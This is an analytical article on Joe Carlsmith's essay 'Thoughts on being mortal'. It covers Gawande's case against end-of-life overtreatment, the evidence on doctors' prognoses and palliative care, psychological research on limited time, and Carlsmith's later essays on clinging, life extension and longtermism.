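# Joe Carlsmith's essay "Thoughts on being mortal"

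## Atul Gawande's Being Mortal and its case against treatment at all costs

*Thoughts on being mortal* is a short personal essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on how to live well knowing that one will die. He published it on his blog, Hands and Cities, on 6 December 2020. It was prompted by *Being Mortal*, a 2014 book in which the surgeon Atul Gawande argues that medicine often serves dying people badly. Carlsmith discusses Gawande's argument in the middle of the essay and develops his own thoughts about how to live from it.

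Carlsmith has a doctorate in philosophy from Oxford. When the essay appeared, he was working at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, which he says he joined full-time at the beginning of 2019. In November 2025 he moved to the AI company Anthropic. He works there on the constitution for Claude, the document that describes how the company wants its AI model to behave, according to *Joe Carlsmith*, a profile on the website of the research organisation Forethought.

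Palliative care and hospice both matter for Gawande's argument. Palliative care aims to relieve the symptoms and distress of a serious illness, whether or not doctors are also treating the illness. Hospice is care for people near death that puts comfort and the patient's own priorities before prolonging life. Gawande explained in Democracy Now!'s *Being Mortal* (2014) that American patients become eligible for hospice in roughly their last six months of life.

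Carlsmith and his readers later used four more terms that he doesn't discuss in the essay. Longtermism is the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome biological limits, including ageing and death. Radical life extension means making healthy human lives much longer than any so far, for instance by slowing or reversing ageing. Cryonics means preserving a body or brain at very low temperature after legal death, in the hope of reviving the person later.

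### The argument

Gawande argues, in Carlsmith's summary, that modern medicine often makes the end of life worse than it has to be. Doctors and institutions put safety and prolonging life first, though the patient may want something else more. In nursing homes this takes away old people's autonomy. In hospitals it leads doctors to recommend treatments with ever smaller chances of ever smaller amounts of extra life, and patients sacrifice their remaining time for those chances. End-of-life treatment is extremely expensive, but Carlsmith points out that Gawande's worry is whether it even helps the people who receive it.

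Gawande spent three years on the research and talked to more than 200 people about their own or a relative's ageing or illness. In *The Best Possible Day* (2014), a newspaper article he adapted from the book, he sums up what he learned: people have priorities besides living longer, and the best way to learn them is to ask. Part of the background is a change in where people die. In 1945 most deaths still happened at home, but by the 1980s only 17% did, Gawande writes in an extract reprinted in Farnam Street's *No Risky Chances*. People now often spend their last days in nursing homes and intensive-care units, amid what he calls "regimented, anonymous routines".

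He also thinks institutions can do better. A reviewer for The Nation retells his example of a nursing home in upstate New York, where the medical director brought in plants, a garden, two dogs, four cats and 100 parakeets in the early 1990s. The residents became more contented, needed far less psychotropic medication and lived longer. This is only one home, so it is better evidence that such a change is possible than that it would work everywhere.

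Carlsmith was most struck by how often doctors and families avoid admitting that death is close. They find it easier to talk about whatever hope remains and to choose the most aggressive treatment. One oncologist in the book often hopes to give a patient a good year or two while the patient is thinking of ten or twenty. In an interview with Breslow (2015), *“Hope is Not a Plan” When Doctors, Patients Talk Death*, Gawande attributed the avoidance to fear. Doctors want to seem competent, which to them means being able to fix the problem, and they don't know what to do when people cry or get angry.

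Gawande includes himself in his criticism of doctors. Sara Monopoli was 34 and eight months pregnant when doctors found advanced lung cancer. She also had thyroid cancer, which Gawande could have removed, but the lung cancer was going to kill her before the thyroid cancer mattered. He couldn't bring himself to tell her that, so he put off the decision about surgery. Later, when she was in a wheelchair and on oxygen, he suggested that her next experimental drug might treat the thyroid cancer too, which he admits was a fantasy. She had four rounds of chemotherapy and experimental therapy, then whole-brain radiation, and died less than a year after the diagnosis.

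### How far doctors overestimate survival

To show how optimistic doctors are, Carlsmith repeats the book's figure that their average estimate of how long terminally ill patients would live was "530% too high". The figure goes back to *Extent and determinants of error in doctors' prognoses in terminally ill patients* by Christakis and Lamont (2000). For 130 consecutive days in 1996, they followed every patient who entered five outpatient hospice programmes in Chicago. They telephoned the referring doctor, asked for a best guess at the patient's survival, and later compared it with the date of death. The analysis covers 343 doctors and 468 patients, whose median survival was 24 days. If a guess within about a third of the actual survival time counts as accurate, 20% of the guesses were accurate, 63% were too optimistic and 17% were too pessimistic.

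The mean ratio of predicted to actual survival was 5.3, which corresponds to an overestimate of 430%, not the book's 530%. If a patient lives 10 days and the doctor predicted 53, the prediction is 43 days, or 430%, too long. The error appears to be Gawande's and not Carlsmith's, since a reader's notes on the book, Njoo's *Being Mortal*, give the same 530% and attribute it to Christakis. The wording of the university's press release may have contributed. UChicago Medicine's *Doctors overestimate survival times for terminal patients* (2000) states that doctors predict patients will live "5.3 times longer than they actually did", which can mean either 5.3 times as long or 530% longer.

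Even the corrected number overstates the typical error. If a doctor expects a patient to live 60 days and the patient dies after 3, the ratio of predicted to actual survival is 20. No underestimate can bring a ratio below zero, so a few very early deaths raise the mean a lot. The medians are less sensitive to this. *A Systematic Review of Predictions of Survival in Palliative Care* reports that the median prediction in the Chicago study was 77 days, which is still about three times the median survival of roughly three weeks.

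The doctors in the study gave their guesses to researchers and not to patients, so the optimism was in what they privately believed. Even a frank doctor would often have given a patient an estimate that was too long. Everyone in the sample had also already entered hospice, which makes it risky to apply the figure to incurable patients in general. Stockler, Tattersall and colleagues (2005), in *Disarming the guarded prognosis*, asked oncologists about 102 newly referred patients with incurable cancer, whose median survival was 12 months. The oncologists gave a worst case, an expected case and a best case for each patient, and these estimates were well calibrated. For example, 10% of patients died sooner than the worst case. So doctors do tend to be optimistic about people very near death, but they can predict survival quite well when patients have more time left and the estimate is a range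 instead of a single date.

### The four questions

Gawande's remedy is a conversation, which he learned from palliative care specialists. It turns on four questions, here in the order in which Carlsmith gives them:

1. What do you understand about what is happening to you and how it may turn out?
2. What do you fear if your condition gets worse?
3. What are your goals if it gets worse?
4. Which sacrifices would you accept for a chance of stopping it, and which would you refuse?

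The doctor then recommends whatever best fits the answers. The questions don't favour less treatment. Gawande told Breslow that some patients want their best chance of survival even if the treatment makes them very sick, and that he can recommend that treatment once he knows this.

Carlsmith mentions a woman with ovarian cancer who hoped to get to her best friend's wedding. She is Jewel Douglass, whose story appears in Open's *Courage in the face of Death*, an extract from the book. The wedding was two days away, but her tumours had partly blocked her intestine and she couldn't keep food down. She was willing to face the facts, but the options (more chemotherapy, risky surgery, or hospice at home) overwhelmed her. So Gawande stopped listing them and asked his questions. She feared never getting home to the people she loved. Her goals were to be free of pain and nausea, to eat, and to get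 back on her feet. When he asked what she would put up with now for the chance of more time later, she said "Not a lot".

Those answers ruled out surgery before the wedding and chemotherapy, which had a slim chance of helping and would spoil the time she had. Gawande drained a litre of fluid from her abdomen, gave her medication for nausea and sent her home. She was back that night and missed the wedding. Surgery was now the best course, but the next morning she cancelled it, afraid it would leave her worse off. Gawande put the odds at 75% that it would make her future better for a while and 25% that it would make it worse. The odds didn't settle the matter for her, but her own instruction to him to take no "risky chances" did. He would clear the blockage only if that proved fairly easy, and otherwise would just put in drainage tubes. During the operation he saw that going on might tear holes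 in the bowel that he could never repair, so he stopped and put in the tubes. Her nausea and pain mostly went away. She went home with hospice care, saw friends and relatives, and died there a few weeks later.

Douglass got neither the wedding nor the ability to eat, but the conversation gave the surgeon a rule for when to stop. The same questions led to a happier result for Peg Bachelder, the piano teacher whom Carlsmith also mentions. She went home on hospice, timed her morphine around lessons and taught for four of her last six weeks. But Gawande picked both stories, so they don't show whether such conversations help most patients.

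Researchers tested this in a randomised trial of the Serious Illness Care Program, which trains clinicians to hold structured conversations of this kind. Dana-Farber's *New study on Serious Illness Care Program underscores significant benefit* lists Gawande among the trial's authors. The trial ran at one cancer centre from 2012 to 2016, with 91 clinicians and 278 patients, according to *The Serious Illness Care Program in Oncology*, a review of the programme. Patients qualified if their clinician would not be surprised if they died within a year. Some clinicians received the training and tools, while the others gave their usual care.

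*Effect of the Serious Illness Care Program in Outpatient Oncology* (Bernacki, Paladino and colleagues, 2019) found no difference in its two primary outcomes, which were whether patients' care matched their goals and how peaceful they were at the end of life. The researchers could evaluate these outcomes in only 64 patients, and according to The Hospitalist's *Outcomes aside, patients deserve the conversation*, they couldn't tell whether the programme had failed or the numbers were too small. Clinicians in the programme had more, earlier and better conversations with patients, and their patients had less anxiety and depression. Those are real benefits if they hold up, but they were secondary outcomes. The central promise, that asking people what they want gets them the care they want, remains unproven.

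### Whether aggressive treatment shortens life

Gawande also makes the stronger claim, which Carlsmith mentions in a parenthesis, that treatment meant to prolong life often shortens it. If that were generally true, patients would rarely have to choose between more time and better time.

The best-known evidence is a trial that Jennifer Temel and colleagues published in 2010. They randomly assigned patients with metastatic lung cancer to standard cancer care alone or to standard care plus monthly palliative care visits starting soon after diagnosis. Median survival was 2.7 months longer in the palliative care group, according to *Individualized approach to palliative care integration*, a recent review. *Are We Losing the Final Fight against Cancer?* gives the medians as 11.6 and 8.9 months, and reports that fewer patients in the palliative care group had aggressive care at the end of life (33%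 against 54%).

This fits Gawande's claim but doesn't establish it. Both groups in Temel's trial had standard cancer care, and one also had palliative care, so the trial didn't test taking aggressive treatment away. The patients given palliative care may have lived longer because they skipped harmful last rounds of chemotherapy, or because someone was managing their symptoms and mood every month. The trial is evidence against the fear that accepting palliative care shortens life.

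Later trials provide stronger evidence that palliative care makes patients more comfortable than that it extends their lives. Creangă-Murariu and colleagues (2025) reviewed 41 randomised trials of palliative care in advanced cancer in *Timing Matters*. According to *Nursing Roles in Early Integration of Palliative and Supportive Care*, a 2026 review, 32 of these trials showed a significant clinical benefit, mainly in quality of life and symptoms. That count does not measure added survival, and the programmes varied widely in timing and frequency. The 2026 review also covers a randomised trial of 136 patients with advanced cancer who had come to an emergency department. Median survival was 289 days for those who began palliative care there and 132 days for those who had usual care, but with so few patients the difference was not statistically significant. Gains in quality of life can also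 be inconsistent. In *Early Integrated Palliative Care in Patients With Advanced Cancer*, a 2024 trial with 144 patients, they appeared at 18 months but not at 12 or 24.

Carlsmith also cites "How Doctors Die", a popular article, for the claim about shortened lives. A reader who had asked why the essay leaves out life extension added that the article's central point, that doctors want fewer interventions at the end of their own lives, has no good data behind it and doesn't match the reader's own experience. Carlsmith was making a different claim, so his argument doesn't depend on this one, but the reader seems to be right about the article. *End-of-Life Care Received by Physicians Compared With Nonphysicians* compared 2,507 doctors who died in Ontario with 7,513 other people who died there. The doctors were no more likely to die at home, and they used both intensive care and palliative care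 more. These records don't show what the doctors would have preferred, and doctors may find it easier to get every kind of care.

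## December 2020: what the essay says about living with death in view

In the first and third of the essay's three parts, Carlsmith writes about what it is like to think about death and how he wants to live because of it. He calls the essay "an amalgam of thoughts about death". He presents a personal aim rather than a theory and never sets out his reasons as a formal argument, but they are clear enough to reconstruct, and psychologists have tested some of the ideas behind them.

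### Pain behind a "smooth" book

Carlsmith found *Being Mortal* "piercingly sad", but its tone struck him as "smooth". Gawande gives his patients dignity, dwells on what they love and can still do, and mostly portrays competent and well-meaning doctors and nurses. Carlsmith senses much more pain, confusion and fear underneath, so he mentions three harsher accounts.

One is *Who By Very Slow Decay* (2013), a post on the blog Slate Star Codex by Scott Alexander, who was then working as a doctor in a Catholic hospital. He describes old patients who no longer know their own names or where they are. They can't move, and strangers keep pushing needles and tubes into them for no reason they can understand. So they scream, attack the staff and pull the tubes out, and the staff tie them down or drug them. Alexander warns that his sample is very biased, because he never sees the people who die peacefully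 at home, but he adds that only about a quarter of old people die at home.

The other two are books. Samuel Shem's *The House of God* is a 1978 satirical novel about hospital interns, and Carlsmith had read only the first few chapters. Anne Boyer's *The Undying* is about her own breast cancer and its treatment. Boyer opens with a line from the Iliad, "Not even if I had ten tongues and ten mouths", and Carlsmith describes her as looking at pain from every angle to find adequate words for it.

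Carlsmith doesn't fault Gawande for the book's smoothness, since it makes a hard subject bearable. The book also describes horrors, such as the American poorhouses of the early 1900s and similar institutions in India today.

Carlsmith values the harsher accounts because he thinks back to them on the rare occasions when he is ill or in pain, and his own discomfort gives him a brief view of how many people are in pain that they can't escape. He compares this to shaking off "a certain kind of fuzziness", and he also feels fear at how helpless people can become. A healthy person can know that many others are suffering and hardly feel it. Carlsmith later thinks about mortality in much the same way, as something everyone knows about but most people feel only occasionally.

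Gawande also describes at length how a body ages: teeth lose their enamel, muscles and brain shrink, and calcium builds up in the blood vessels. This reminds Carlsmith of *Patikulamanasikara*, a Buddhist meditation on the body's repulsiveness. The meditator lists the body's parts, such as head hair, bile, phlegm and skin oil, to overcome lust and attachment. Carlsmith has almost the opposite reaction to Gawande's list. He feels tenderness, warmth and fear for the trillions of cells that have kept him going for years. These processes are blind, but to him they are "still in some sense trying", and eventually they fail. Thinking about his body's decay makes him more attached to it.

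### Learning the lesson early

In the third part Carlsmith turns to Gawande's four questions for dying patients. Reading about what these patients wanted, he felt "death's capacity to bring life into focus". He calls it a familiar motif. A patient leaves the hospital with a terminal diagnosis and suddenly sees what matters, and how precious the things she already had were. He thinks Tim McGraw's song "Live Like You Were Dying" expresses this well. He then says that one of his guiding goals has long been "to start early on this". The reasoning seems to be:

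1. A terminal diagnosis often shows people what matters most to them and how precious it is.
2. Those things mattered just as much before the diagnosis.
3. Someone who sees this only at the end has lived most of their life without seeing it.
4. So it is better to learn it as early and as deeply as possible, and to live by it the whole time.

I think step 2 is the one to question, because it is only partly true. If a dying woman makes peace with her brother, she has probably learned something that was true for years. But if she stops saving for retirement, she is just adjusting to having little time left, and a healthy 30-year-old who copied her would be making a mistake.

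Carlsmith's wording allows for this, because he wants to have done what he would have wanted himself to do "at least in expectation". Judging a choice in expectation means weighing its possible outcomes by how likely they were when one made it. A healthy 30-year-old will probably live for decades, so studying and saving are good choices in expectation, even for the few who die the next year. So Carlsmith's phrase is a better guide than the song's title. He aims to live like someone who could die at any time but probably won't die soon.

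Alexander's post suggests another reason to start early, which Carlsmith doesn't mention. Alexander is less afraid of getting a terminal disease than of slowly becoming bedridden and demented. People who die that way may never have the moment of clarity that a terminal diagnosis gives others.

Living with death in view often feels easiest to Carlsmith when he is alone. In company, habits, fears and comfortable defaults get in the way. The approach of death doesn't guarantee closeness, either. He remembers a funeral where even the family's remarks seemed formulaic and distant to him. He attributes this partly to the difficulty of speaking in public, but it also reminded him that some kinds of closeness never happen. Reading Gawande and writing the essay left him with "some small measure" of the awareness he wants, and only "for now". He notices how soft his clothes are and that he can run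 and climb stairs, and he feels that some projects are urgent and some of his hesitations shallow.

### Giving life away "on purpose"

The essay ends with the thought that "you can't keep any of it", so all one can do with one's life is "give it away on purpose". Carlsmith writes that the remaining question is "where and to what".

The argument has three premises. Time passes whatever people do, so nobody can save an afternoon for later. Life ends, which limits the total, so an afternoon spent on one thing is lost to everything else. And people have some choice about how they spend their time. Putting off that choice therefore saves no time.

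That much is sound, but Carlsmith's wording goes a little further. He writes that "there's nothing to hold back for", but people sensibly hold back money and effort for later years, even though they can't hold anything back forever. The word "give" also suggests that the time should benefit someone or something else, which the argument doesn't establish. Its premises are equally consistent with choosing to spend every day on one's own pleasure.

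Only the premise that life ends is about death, since an immortal person couldn't save an afternoon for later either. In early 2021, Carlsmith discussed what much longer lives would change.

It is easy to read more into the ending than he wrote, because three different claims sound alike:

- Being aware of death teaches people something about how to live.
- Death is good.
- People should accept death.

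Carlsmith claims only that awareness of death teaches something. It doesn't follow that death is good or that we shouldn't want to prevent it. Losing your sight for a week might teach you how much it is worth, but that wouldn't make blindness good, and you would still want a cure. One reader who liked the essay concluded that people would be happier if they accepted that their days are numbered, but Carlsmith doesn't argue for that. The reader who asked about life extension had a better point, that Carlsmith seems to assume death is inevitable. He does write as though everyone will die, but his sadness over Gawande's patients and his fear for his own body suggest that he doesn't approve of death.

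### What people want when time is short

Whether awareness of death teaches anything is partly a question for psychologists. Gawande draws on the work of Laura Carstensen at Stanford, who developed socioemotional selectivity theory. According to *Taking time seriously* (1999), a classic statement of the theory, people who see their time as open-ended prioritize gaining knowledge, while people who see it as limited prioritize emotional goals. On this theory, older people's goals usually differ from those of the young because older people usually think they have less time left, not because of age itself.

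In the standard test, people imagine that they have half an hour free and choose whom to spend it with: a close relative, a new acquaintance they have a lot in common with, or a writer whose book they have read. Older people tend to choose the relative, while younger people's choices are more evenly spread. In *Influence of time on social preferences*, Fung, Carstensen and Lutz (1999) found that older people's preference for familiar partners disappeared when they imagined a much longer future. They also tracked preferences in Hong Kong around its 1997 handover to China, which many residents saw as the end of an era. A year before the handover, only older people preferred familiar partners. Two months before, younger people did too, and a year after, the age difference had returned.

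The pandemic allowed a larger test. Jiang and Carstensen (2023), in *COVID-19 reduced age differences in social motivation*, preregistered their hypotheses and asked the same question in four separate American samples, two at the first peak and two after vaccines had arrived. These percentages chose the relative:

| Survey | People | Aged 18–35 | Aged 36–59 | Aged 60 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
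| April 2020 | 254 | 66% | 71% | 77% |
| May 2020 | 577 | 65% | 67% | 72% |
| March 2021 | 527 | 58% | 71% | 73% |
| June 2021 | 490 | 51% | 63% | 71% |

The age differences were statistically significant only in 2021. A gap of 11 points in a sample of 254 could easily be real and still miss significance, so it is safer to say that the gap was smaller in 2020 than to conclude, as Jiang and Carstensen do, that young people's preferences were indistinguishable from those of older people at the peak. They also had no baseline from before the pandemic and didn't measure how much time people thought they had left. Many people were cut off from their families that spring, which could have made a chat with a relative more attractive even to someone who wasn't thinking about death. When the researchers asked one sample for their reasons, most said family made them feel calm and protected.

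If the theory is right, this is a problem for step 2 of Carlsmith's reasoning. Young people's goals changed when time seemed short and changed back when the threat receded. Older people's goals changed when they merely imagined having more time. That looks more like adjusting to circumstances than learning a lesson, since people should keep a lesson once they have learned it. But choosing whom to spend half an hour with reveals little about what someone has understood about life. Fung and Fung's (2024) review, *Emotionally meaningful goals in late adulthood*, found that researchers most often defined the theory's emotional goals as a preference for positive things over negative ones, which is narrower than what Carlsmith means.

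*Living With Limited Time* (Sullivan-Singh, Stanton and Low, 2015) is the study closest to his own example. The researchers compared the goals of 113 women with metastatic breast cancer with those of 50 women without cancer, matched for age and education. As predicted, the women with cancer put more emphasis on goals that suit a short future. The researchers also expected them to pay more attention to happy faces than to sad or angry ones and to remember them better, as older people had in earlier work, but they found neither effect. So a diagnosis seems to change people's goals but not what they notice. The patients had an estimated six months or more to live, and most of those who declined to take part said they were too ill or too busy, so the study provides little evidence about the last weeks of life.

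Clearer priorities don't necessarily make people feel better. Over the next three months, the women whose goals suited a short future had fewer intrusive thoughts about cancer. But Sullivan-Singh and colleagues also describe an earlier study from Hong Kong during the 2003 SARS epidemic, in which distress fell more slowly afterwards among younger people who had chosen the close partner.

Carstensen's theory is supposed to explain why older people tend to be happier, but studies have cast doubt on the idea that seeing one's future as short improves well-being. Shavit, Barnes and Carstensen (2022), in *Limited future time perspective is associated with lower emotional well-being*, surveyed 1,101 Americans aged 18 to 98 early in the pandemic. They expected people who saw their future as short to feel better, but these people felt worse, at every age. Chu and Carstensen (2022) acknowledge in *Revisiting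 the role of perceived time horizons in socioemotional selectivity theory* that several studies found no benefit from a short horizon, and that some linked it to lower well-being.

Carstensen's group responded by separating the belief that time is short from the habit of valuing it. Matteson, Chu and Carstensen (2022), in *Time horizons versus time savoring*, asked 1,384 people how much they savoured their time. Older people savoured it somewhat more (a correlation of 0.23), and this statistically accounted for part of their greater happiness. *What's time got to do with it?* (2024) develops the idea into a scale of how much people appreciate their remaining time. The distinction suits Carlsmith, who wants to treasure his time, not just know that it will run out. But the researchers introduced the new measure after getting disappointing results with the old one, and a correlation can't show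 whether savouring makes people happy or happy people savour more.

Experiments are better evidence on that, and they also bear on whether people can learn the lesson early. *Time's scarcity promotes emotional savoring* (Kurtz, 2022) describes one with university students about six weeks before graduation. Some wrote about how little time they had left at college, and others about how much. Two weeks later, those who had thought of their time as short appreciated college more, and their happiness had risen. In another experiment, first- and second-year students who weren't about to leave spent a month imagining that they would move away in thirty days. They became happier than a control group who only tracked their daily activities.

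So people can get some of the benefit of an ending long before it comes, as Carlsmith hopes. But these students were imagining the end of college, which is much less frightening than death, and the experiments lasted only weeks. We can't tell from them whether anyone can keep up this kind of awareness for decades.

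## Early 2021: wanting a much longer life without clinging to it

Two readers of *Thoughts on being mortal* brought up longer lives, from opposite sides. One thought Carlsmith was assuming that death is inevitable, and found this surprising because his interests overlap with those of LessWrong, a forum where cryonics and longevity research are familiar topics. The reader asked whether Carlsmith thought cryonics and "longevity escape velocity" had a negligible chance of working, or just wasn't discussing them. Longevity escape velocity is the point at which medicine adds at least a year to people's remaining life expectancy every year, so that they don't die of old age.

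It is unclear who wrote this comment, and no reply from Carlsmith appears under it. He may have answered elsewhere, since he also posted the essay on LessWrong on 1 January 2021. The site's *Death* page, which indexes posts on the subject, shows five comments on the essay there.

The other reader, on the Effective Altruism Forum, worried about "the Life-Extension crowd", because "clinging to life as long as possible" already causes a lot of misery in hospitals. The reader acknowledged that transhumanists hope to stay young and healthy, but thought that was much harder to achieve than making people take longer to die.

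The first reader's question is still open. In cryonics, technicians replace the blood with a kind of antifreeze and cool the body until chemical reactions almost stop. According to Asterisk's *Brain Freeze*, every 10 °C of cooling halves the speed of reactions, and cooling to the temperature of liquid nitrogen halves it about 22 times, so one second's worth of decay takes 48 days. But preserving a brain perfectly has proved much harder than the founders of cryonics expected. epocrates' *1 in 4 doctors say brain preservation after death could work* (2026) summarises a survey of physicians and puts the number of people preserved so far at several hundred. Doctors' opinions are weak evidence about a technology that depends on future inventions. Carlsmith could reasonably write as though he will die, but he had no good grounds for certainty.

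### Caring and clinging

On 24 January 2021, seven weeks after the essay on mortality, Carlsmith published *On clinging*. It bears directly on the second reader's worry, but he doesn't mention either comment or the earlier essay, so there is no sign that he wrote it as a reply. Clinging is his word for a tense, contracted way of wanting or fearing something. He finds a lot of it in jealousy, greed and bitterness, but not in the cruelty of a villain like Voldemort, so it isn't just a name for bad attitudes. Grief can also hurt terribly without it.

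His central claim is that how much people cling and how much they care can vary separately. His best example is someone who finds a lump that might be cancer. A simple account of their distress would be:

Belief that it might be cancer + desire that it not be cancer = suffering

If that account were complete, there would be two ways to suffer less. One is to change the belief by saying that it will surely be fine, but nobody knows that, and the worried person may stop trusting anyone who says it. The other is to change the desire by deciding that cancer wouldn't be so bad, which is false. Distraction helps for a while but doesn't resolve the worry.

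Suppose two people find a lump. Both think there is a one in ten chance of cancer, and both want equally badly not to have it. One searches the internet all night. The other makes a doctor's appointment, perhaps reads a little about the risk, and turns to other things. The first person suffers much more, despite having the same belief and desire, and Carlsmith's explanation is that this person is clinging. So a third way to suffer less is to stop clinging, which doesn't require anyone to deny that cancer would be terrible.

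A defender of the simple account could reply that the first person has an extra desire, to be certain right now, so desires alone would explain the sleepless night. But Carlsmith is mainly criticising the idea that desires differ only in strength. His practical point, that people can lose the panic and still care just as much about their health, holds either way.

Clinging can also lead to bad decisions. Carlsmith writes that people who cling sometimes seem to treat an outcome as "infinitely bad", so that avoiding it becomes something like a hard constraint. He doesn't apply this to medicine, but it fits the decisions Gawande criticises. If death is infinitely bad, any chance of delaying it is worth any amount of suffering, and a patient never has a reason to refuse the next treatment. Someone who loves life without clinging to it can weigh the chance of more time against the suffering and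 refuse the treatment.

Carlsmith speculates that clinging may be useful, like the flinch from a hot stove, because it takes over when some part of the mind thinks the stakes are too high for calm deliberation. But he assumes that he himself rarely clings too little.

### Loving life and facing death

Carlsmith applies his ideas about mortality to people who want to avoid ageing and live much longer than a normal lifetime. Others often find this desire unattractive and tell them to accept the nature of things. He suggests that these critics may be objecting to the clinging they expect to find, "a kind of greed for life" and a desperate aversion to death. Some who want longer lives may feel that way, but they don't have to. They can want more life because they love it, as someone loves playing with their daughter or listening to a symphony. They can also face death without flinching, as they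 would a powerful enemy, and fight it even without much hope.

This answers part of the second reader's worry, since a person can want to live for centuries without wanting it desperately. But Carlsmith shows only that this is possible. He gives no evidence about how common it is, and he admits that caring more about something may make it harder not to cling to it. He defends the desire for a very long life against one criticism, but he doesn't recommend it or say that he has it himself.

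Aubrey de Grey, an advocate of research against ageing, gave a different answer to the charge of selfishness in Cato Unbound's *Old People Are People Too* (2007). He wrote that he was mostly motivated by how many other people's lives he might save, but that good deeds done for bad reasons are still good. This is a better defence of the research, since a drug works equally well whatever its inventor's motives. But it doesn't help people who want to live longer without that wish making them miserable, and Carlsmith's distinction is more useful to them.

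A Zen practitioner commenting on LessWrong's copy of *On clinging* objected that Carlsmith's understanding of Buddhism was too shallow. The commenter argued that suffering comes from the constant pressure to make things go one way and not another, and that caring is part of that pressure. If so, someone who loves life calmly will still suffer over losing it, but will be less distressed by that suffering. Carlsmith had already said that he didn't know whether his reading of the Buddha was accurate, and his argument about longer lives doesn't depend on it. He never promises that people who stop clinging will stop hurting, and he counts sadness among the feelings that remain.

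On the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader compared Carlsmith's notion of clinging to craving as tranquilism describes it. Tranquilism is the view that a moment is as good as it can be for someone if they have no craving to change it. If that is true, it is hard to see what a person who had stopped craving would gain from another century. Carlsmith replied that he hadn't engaged much with the view. He thought the two notions were similar, but he wouldn't say that an experience without clinging is as good as it can be. His reply implies that more joy and love could still be worth having, which the calm desire for a long life seems to require.

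### A vast future made of ordinary lifespans

*Actually possible*, Carlsmith's essay on Utopia, appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum on 18 January 2021, six days before *On clinging*. Following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, he uses the word "Utopia" for a profoundly good future, and stresses that people could physically build one. He thinks most descriptions of Utopia are too much like the present with its problems removed. To illustrate the mistake, he quotes Bostrom on apes who wonder whether to evolve into humans and list "a lot of bananas" as an advantage.

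In the same passage, Bostrom mentions a civilisation with "brains the size of planets and billion-year life spans" to explain why nobody today should try to design one, not to propose radical life extension. Carlsmith comments only on the brains. The phrase sounds silly to him, but he thinks it points in the right direction, because minds could become far more capable than ours. He considers the case for enhancing human capacities extremely strong, provided people do it safely and ethically once it becomes possible.

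Carlsmith says little about how long anyone would live. He focuses mainly on how good life could be, taking its best moments, such as those of love or beauty, and imagining going much further in the same direction. He also contrasts Utopia with Heaven. Utopia would be a physical world with frictions and limits, and he writes, "There are no promises of perfection here, or of eternity." So even in this essay, he doesn't expect people to abolish death, though they might postpone it for a very long time.

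Carlsmith mentions the objection that thinking about how much better life could be can "smack of greed and dissatisfaction". He doesn't answer it at length there, but the distinction he drew six days later suggests an answer, which is that someone can hope for a much better future and still appreciate the present.

Longtermism gets a fuller treatment in Carlsmith's *On future people, looking back at 21st century longtermism*, published on 22 March 2021. He starts with a cautious estimate. If the earth stays habitable for hundreds of millions of years and supports ten billion people per century, some 10^16 people might live here, about a million times as many as are alive today. Then he repeats a much larger estimate by Bostrom for the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own:

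1. Suppose it has ten thousand billion stars (10^13), and each can support ten billion people (10^10). That makes 10^23 people at any one time.
2. If this population lasts a hundred billion years (10^11), the total is 10^34 person-years.
3. At 100 years per life, that is 10^32 lives.

The third step assumes ordinary lifespans, so this case for caring about the future doesn't depend on longer ones. If everyone lived for 1,000 years and the population stayed the same, the final number would fall from 10^32 lives to 10^31, but the number of person-years wouldn't change. Anyone who cares about person-years, as Jeff Kaufman does in his blog post *Not Very Anti-Death*, can therefore think human extinction would be a disaster and still not mind much whether the same years belong to a few long lives or many short ones.

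Carlsmith calls the number of lives a flawed lower bound on value, a way of gesturing at something that people today can't yet understand. He imagines distant descendants who look back at our century and who care about, among other things, friendships, discoveries, songs, and something like memorials and funerals, so he pictures people still losing one another billions of years from now.

### Whether the lesson needs a short life

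In the 2020 essay, Carlsmith asks readers to learn now what people often learn only when they are dying. His essays of early 2021 don't discuss whether people who could live for a thousand years would still have anything to learn, but other philosophers have argued about this for decades.

Bernard Williams made the classic case against immortality in "The Makropulos Case" (1973). He discusses Elina Makropulos, a character in a play by Karel Čapek, who has taken an elixir and been 42 years old for 300 years. She has become bored and cold, and she refuses to take more. Williams thinks this would happen to anyone. On his view, people keep going because they have desires that give them a reason to stay alive at all, such as wanting to finish a book or raise a child. If someone's character stays the same forever, they will eventually use up everything that could satisfy such desires. If their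 character keeps changing so that new desires replace the old ones, it becomes unclear why the person today should care about that distant future.

Samuel Scheffler's argument in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) applies even to someone who is never bored. People value things partly by choosing between them, which they have to do because their time is limited. They also understand their lives as a series of stages, and ideas like health, danger and loss depend on the possibility of dying. Scheffler concludes that if nobody could die, people might not be able to value their lives in anything like the way they do now. This is the strongest argument that Carlsmith's lesson needs death, because without death there might be nothing we would recognise as precious for the lesson to be about.

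But both arguments are about endless life, which radical life extension wouldn't provide. The philosopher Alexandre Erler points out that people would still die of accidents and homicide even if researchers defeated ageing completely. If everyone had a constant 1 in 1,000 chance of dying each year, they would live another 1,000 years on average, but only about 37% would survive that long, and fewer than 1 in 20,000 would survive 10,000 years. Death would still be certain in practice, and people would still have to choose between things, though less often and less urgently.

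Williams's argument doesn't support dying at 80 either. He thought death is usually bad for people who still have things to live for, so on his view they have a reason to want more time until those things run out. Erler adds that life extension would be a choice, so people who became bored could stop. John Martin Fischer replied to Williams that many pleasures don't wear out. A person may climb a mountain once to prove that they can and never want to do it again, but good food, music and friendship remain enjoyable as long as they are spaced out.

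These replies leave some difficulties. Richard Ngo, who is sympathetic to the case against death, writes in *My attitude towards death* (2022) that many of his goals are hard to extend over centuries. He can't really picture a successful thousand-year career, and what he pictures when he tries isn't what motivates him now. This gives Williams some support, though people usually don't need to picture their whole future to want to live another year.

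In his blog post *Is death bad?* (2018), Ngo also discusses the philosopher Derek Parfit's view that being the same person over time is a matter of degree. He considers whether this makes death less frightening, since a young person's 80-year-old self is only partly the same person. He notes that the view gives the old little comfort, and comforts the young only by taking away the prospect of a long life. Similarly, if Williams's worry about changing too much is right, very long lives offer less than they seem to, but that is a disappointment, not a reason to be glad of death.

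Nicholas Agar has argued that longer lives would make people more afraid, because they would have much more to lose. That would count against Carlsmith's hope that people can care deeply about living without clinging to it. Bhattacharya and Simpson (2014), in *Life in Over-abundance*, reply that Agar relies on doubtful assumptions about how rational people are and how they think about risk. They argue that even if those assumptions were true, fear would be unlikely to dominate people's lives, though nobody has lived long enough to test this.

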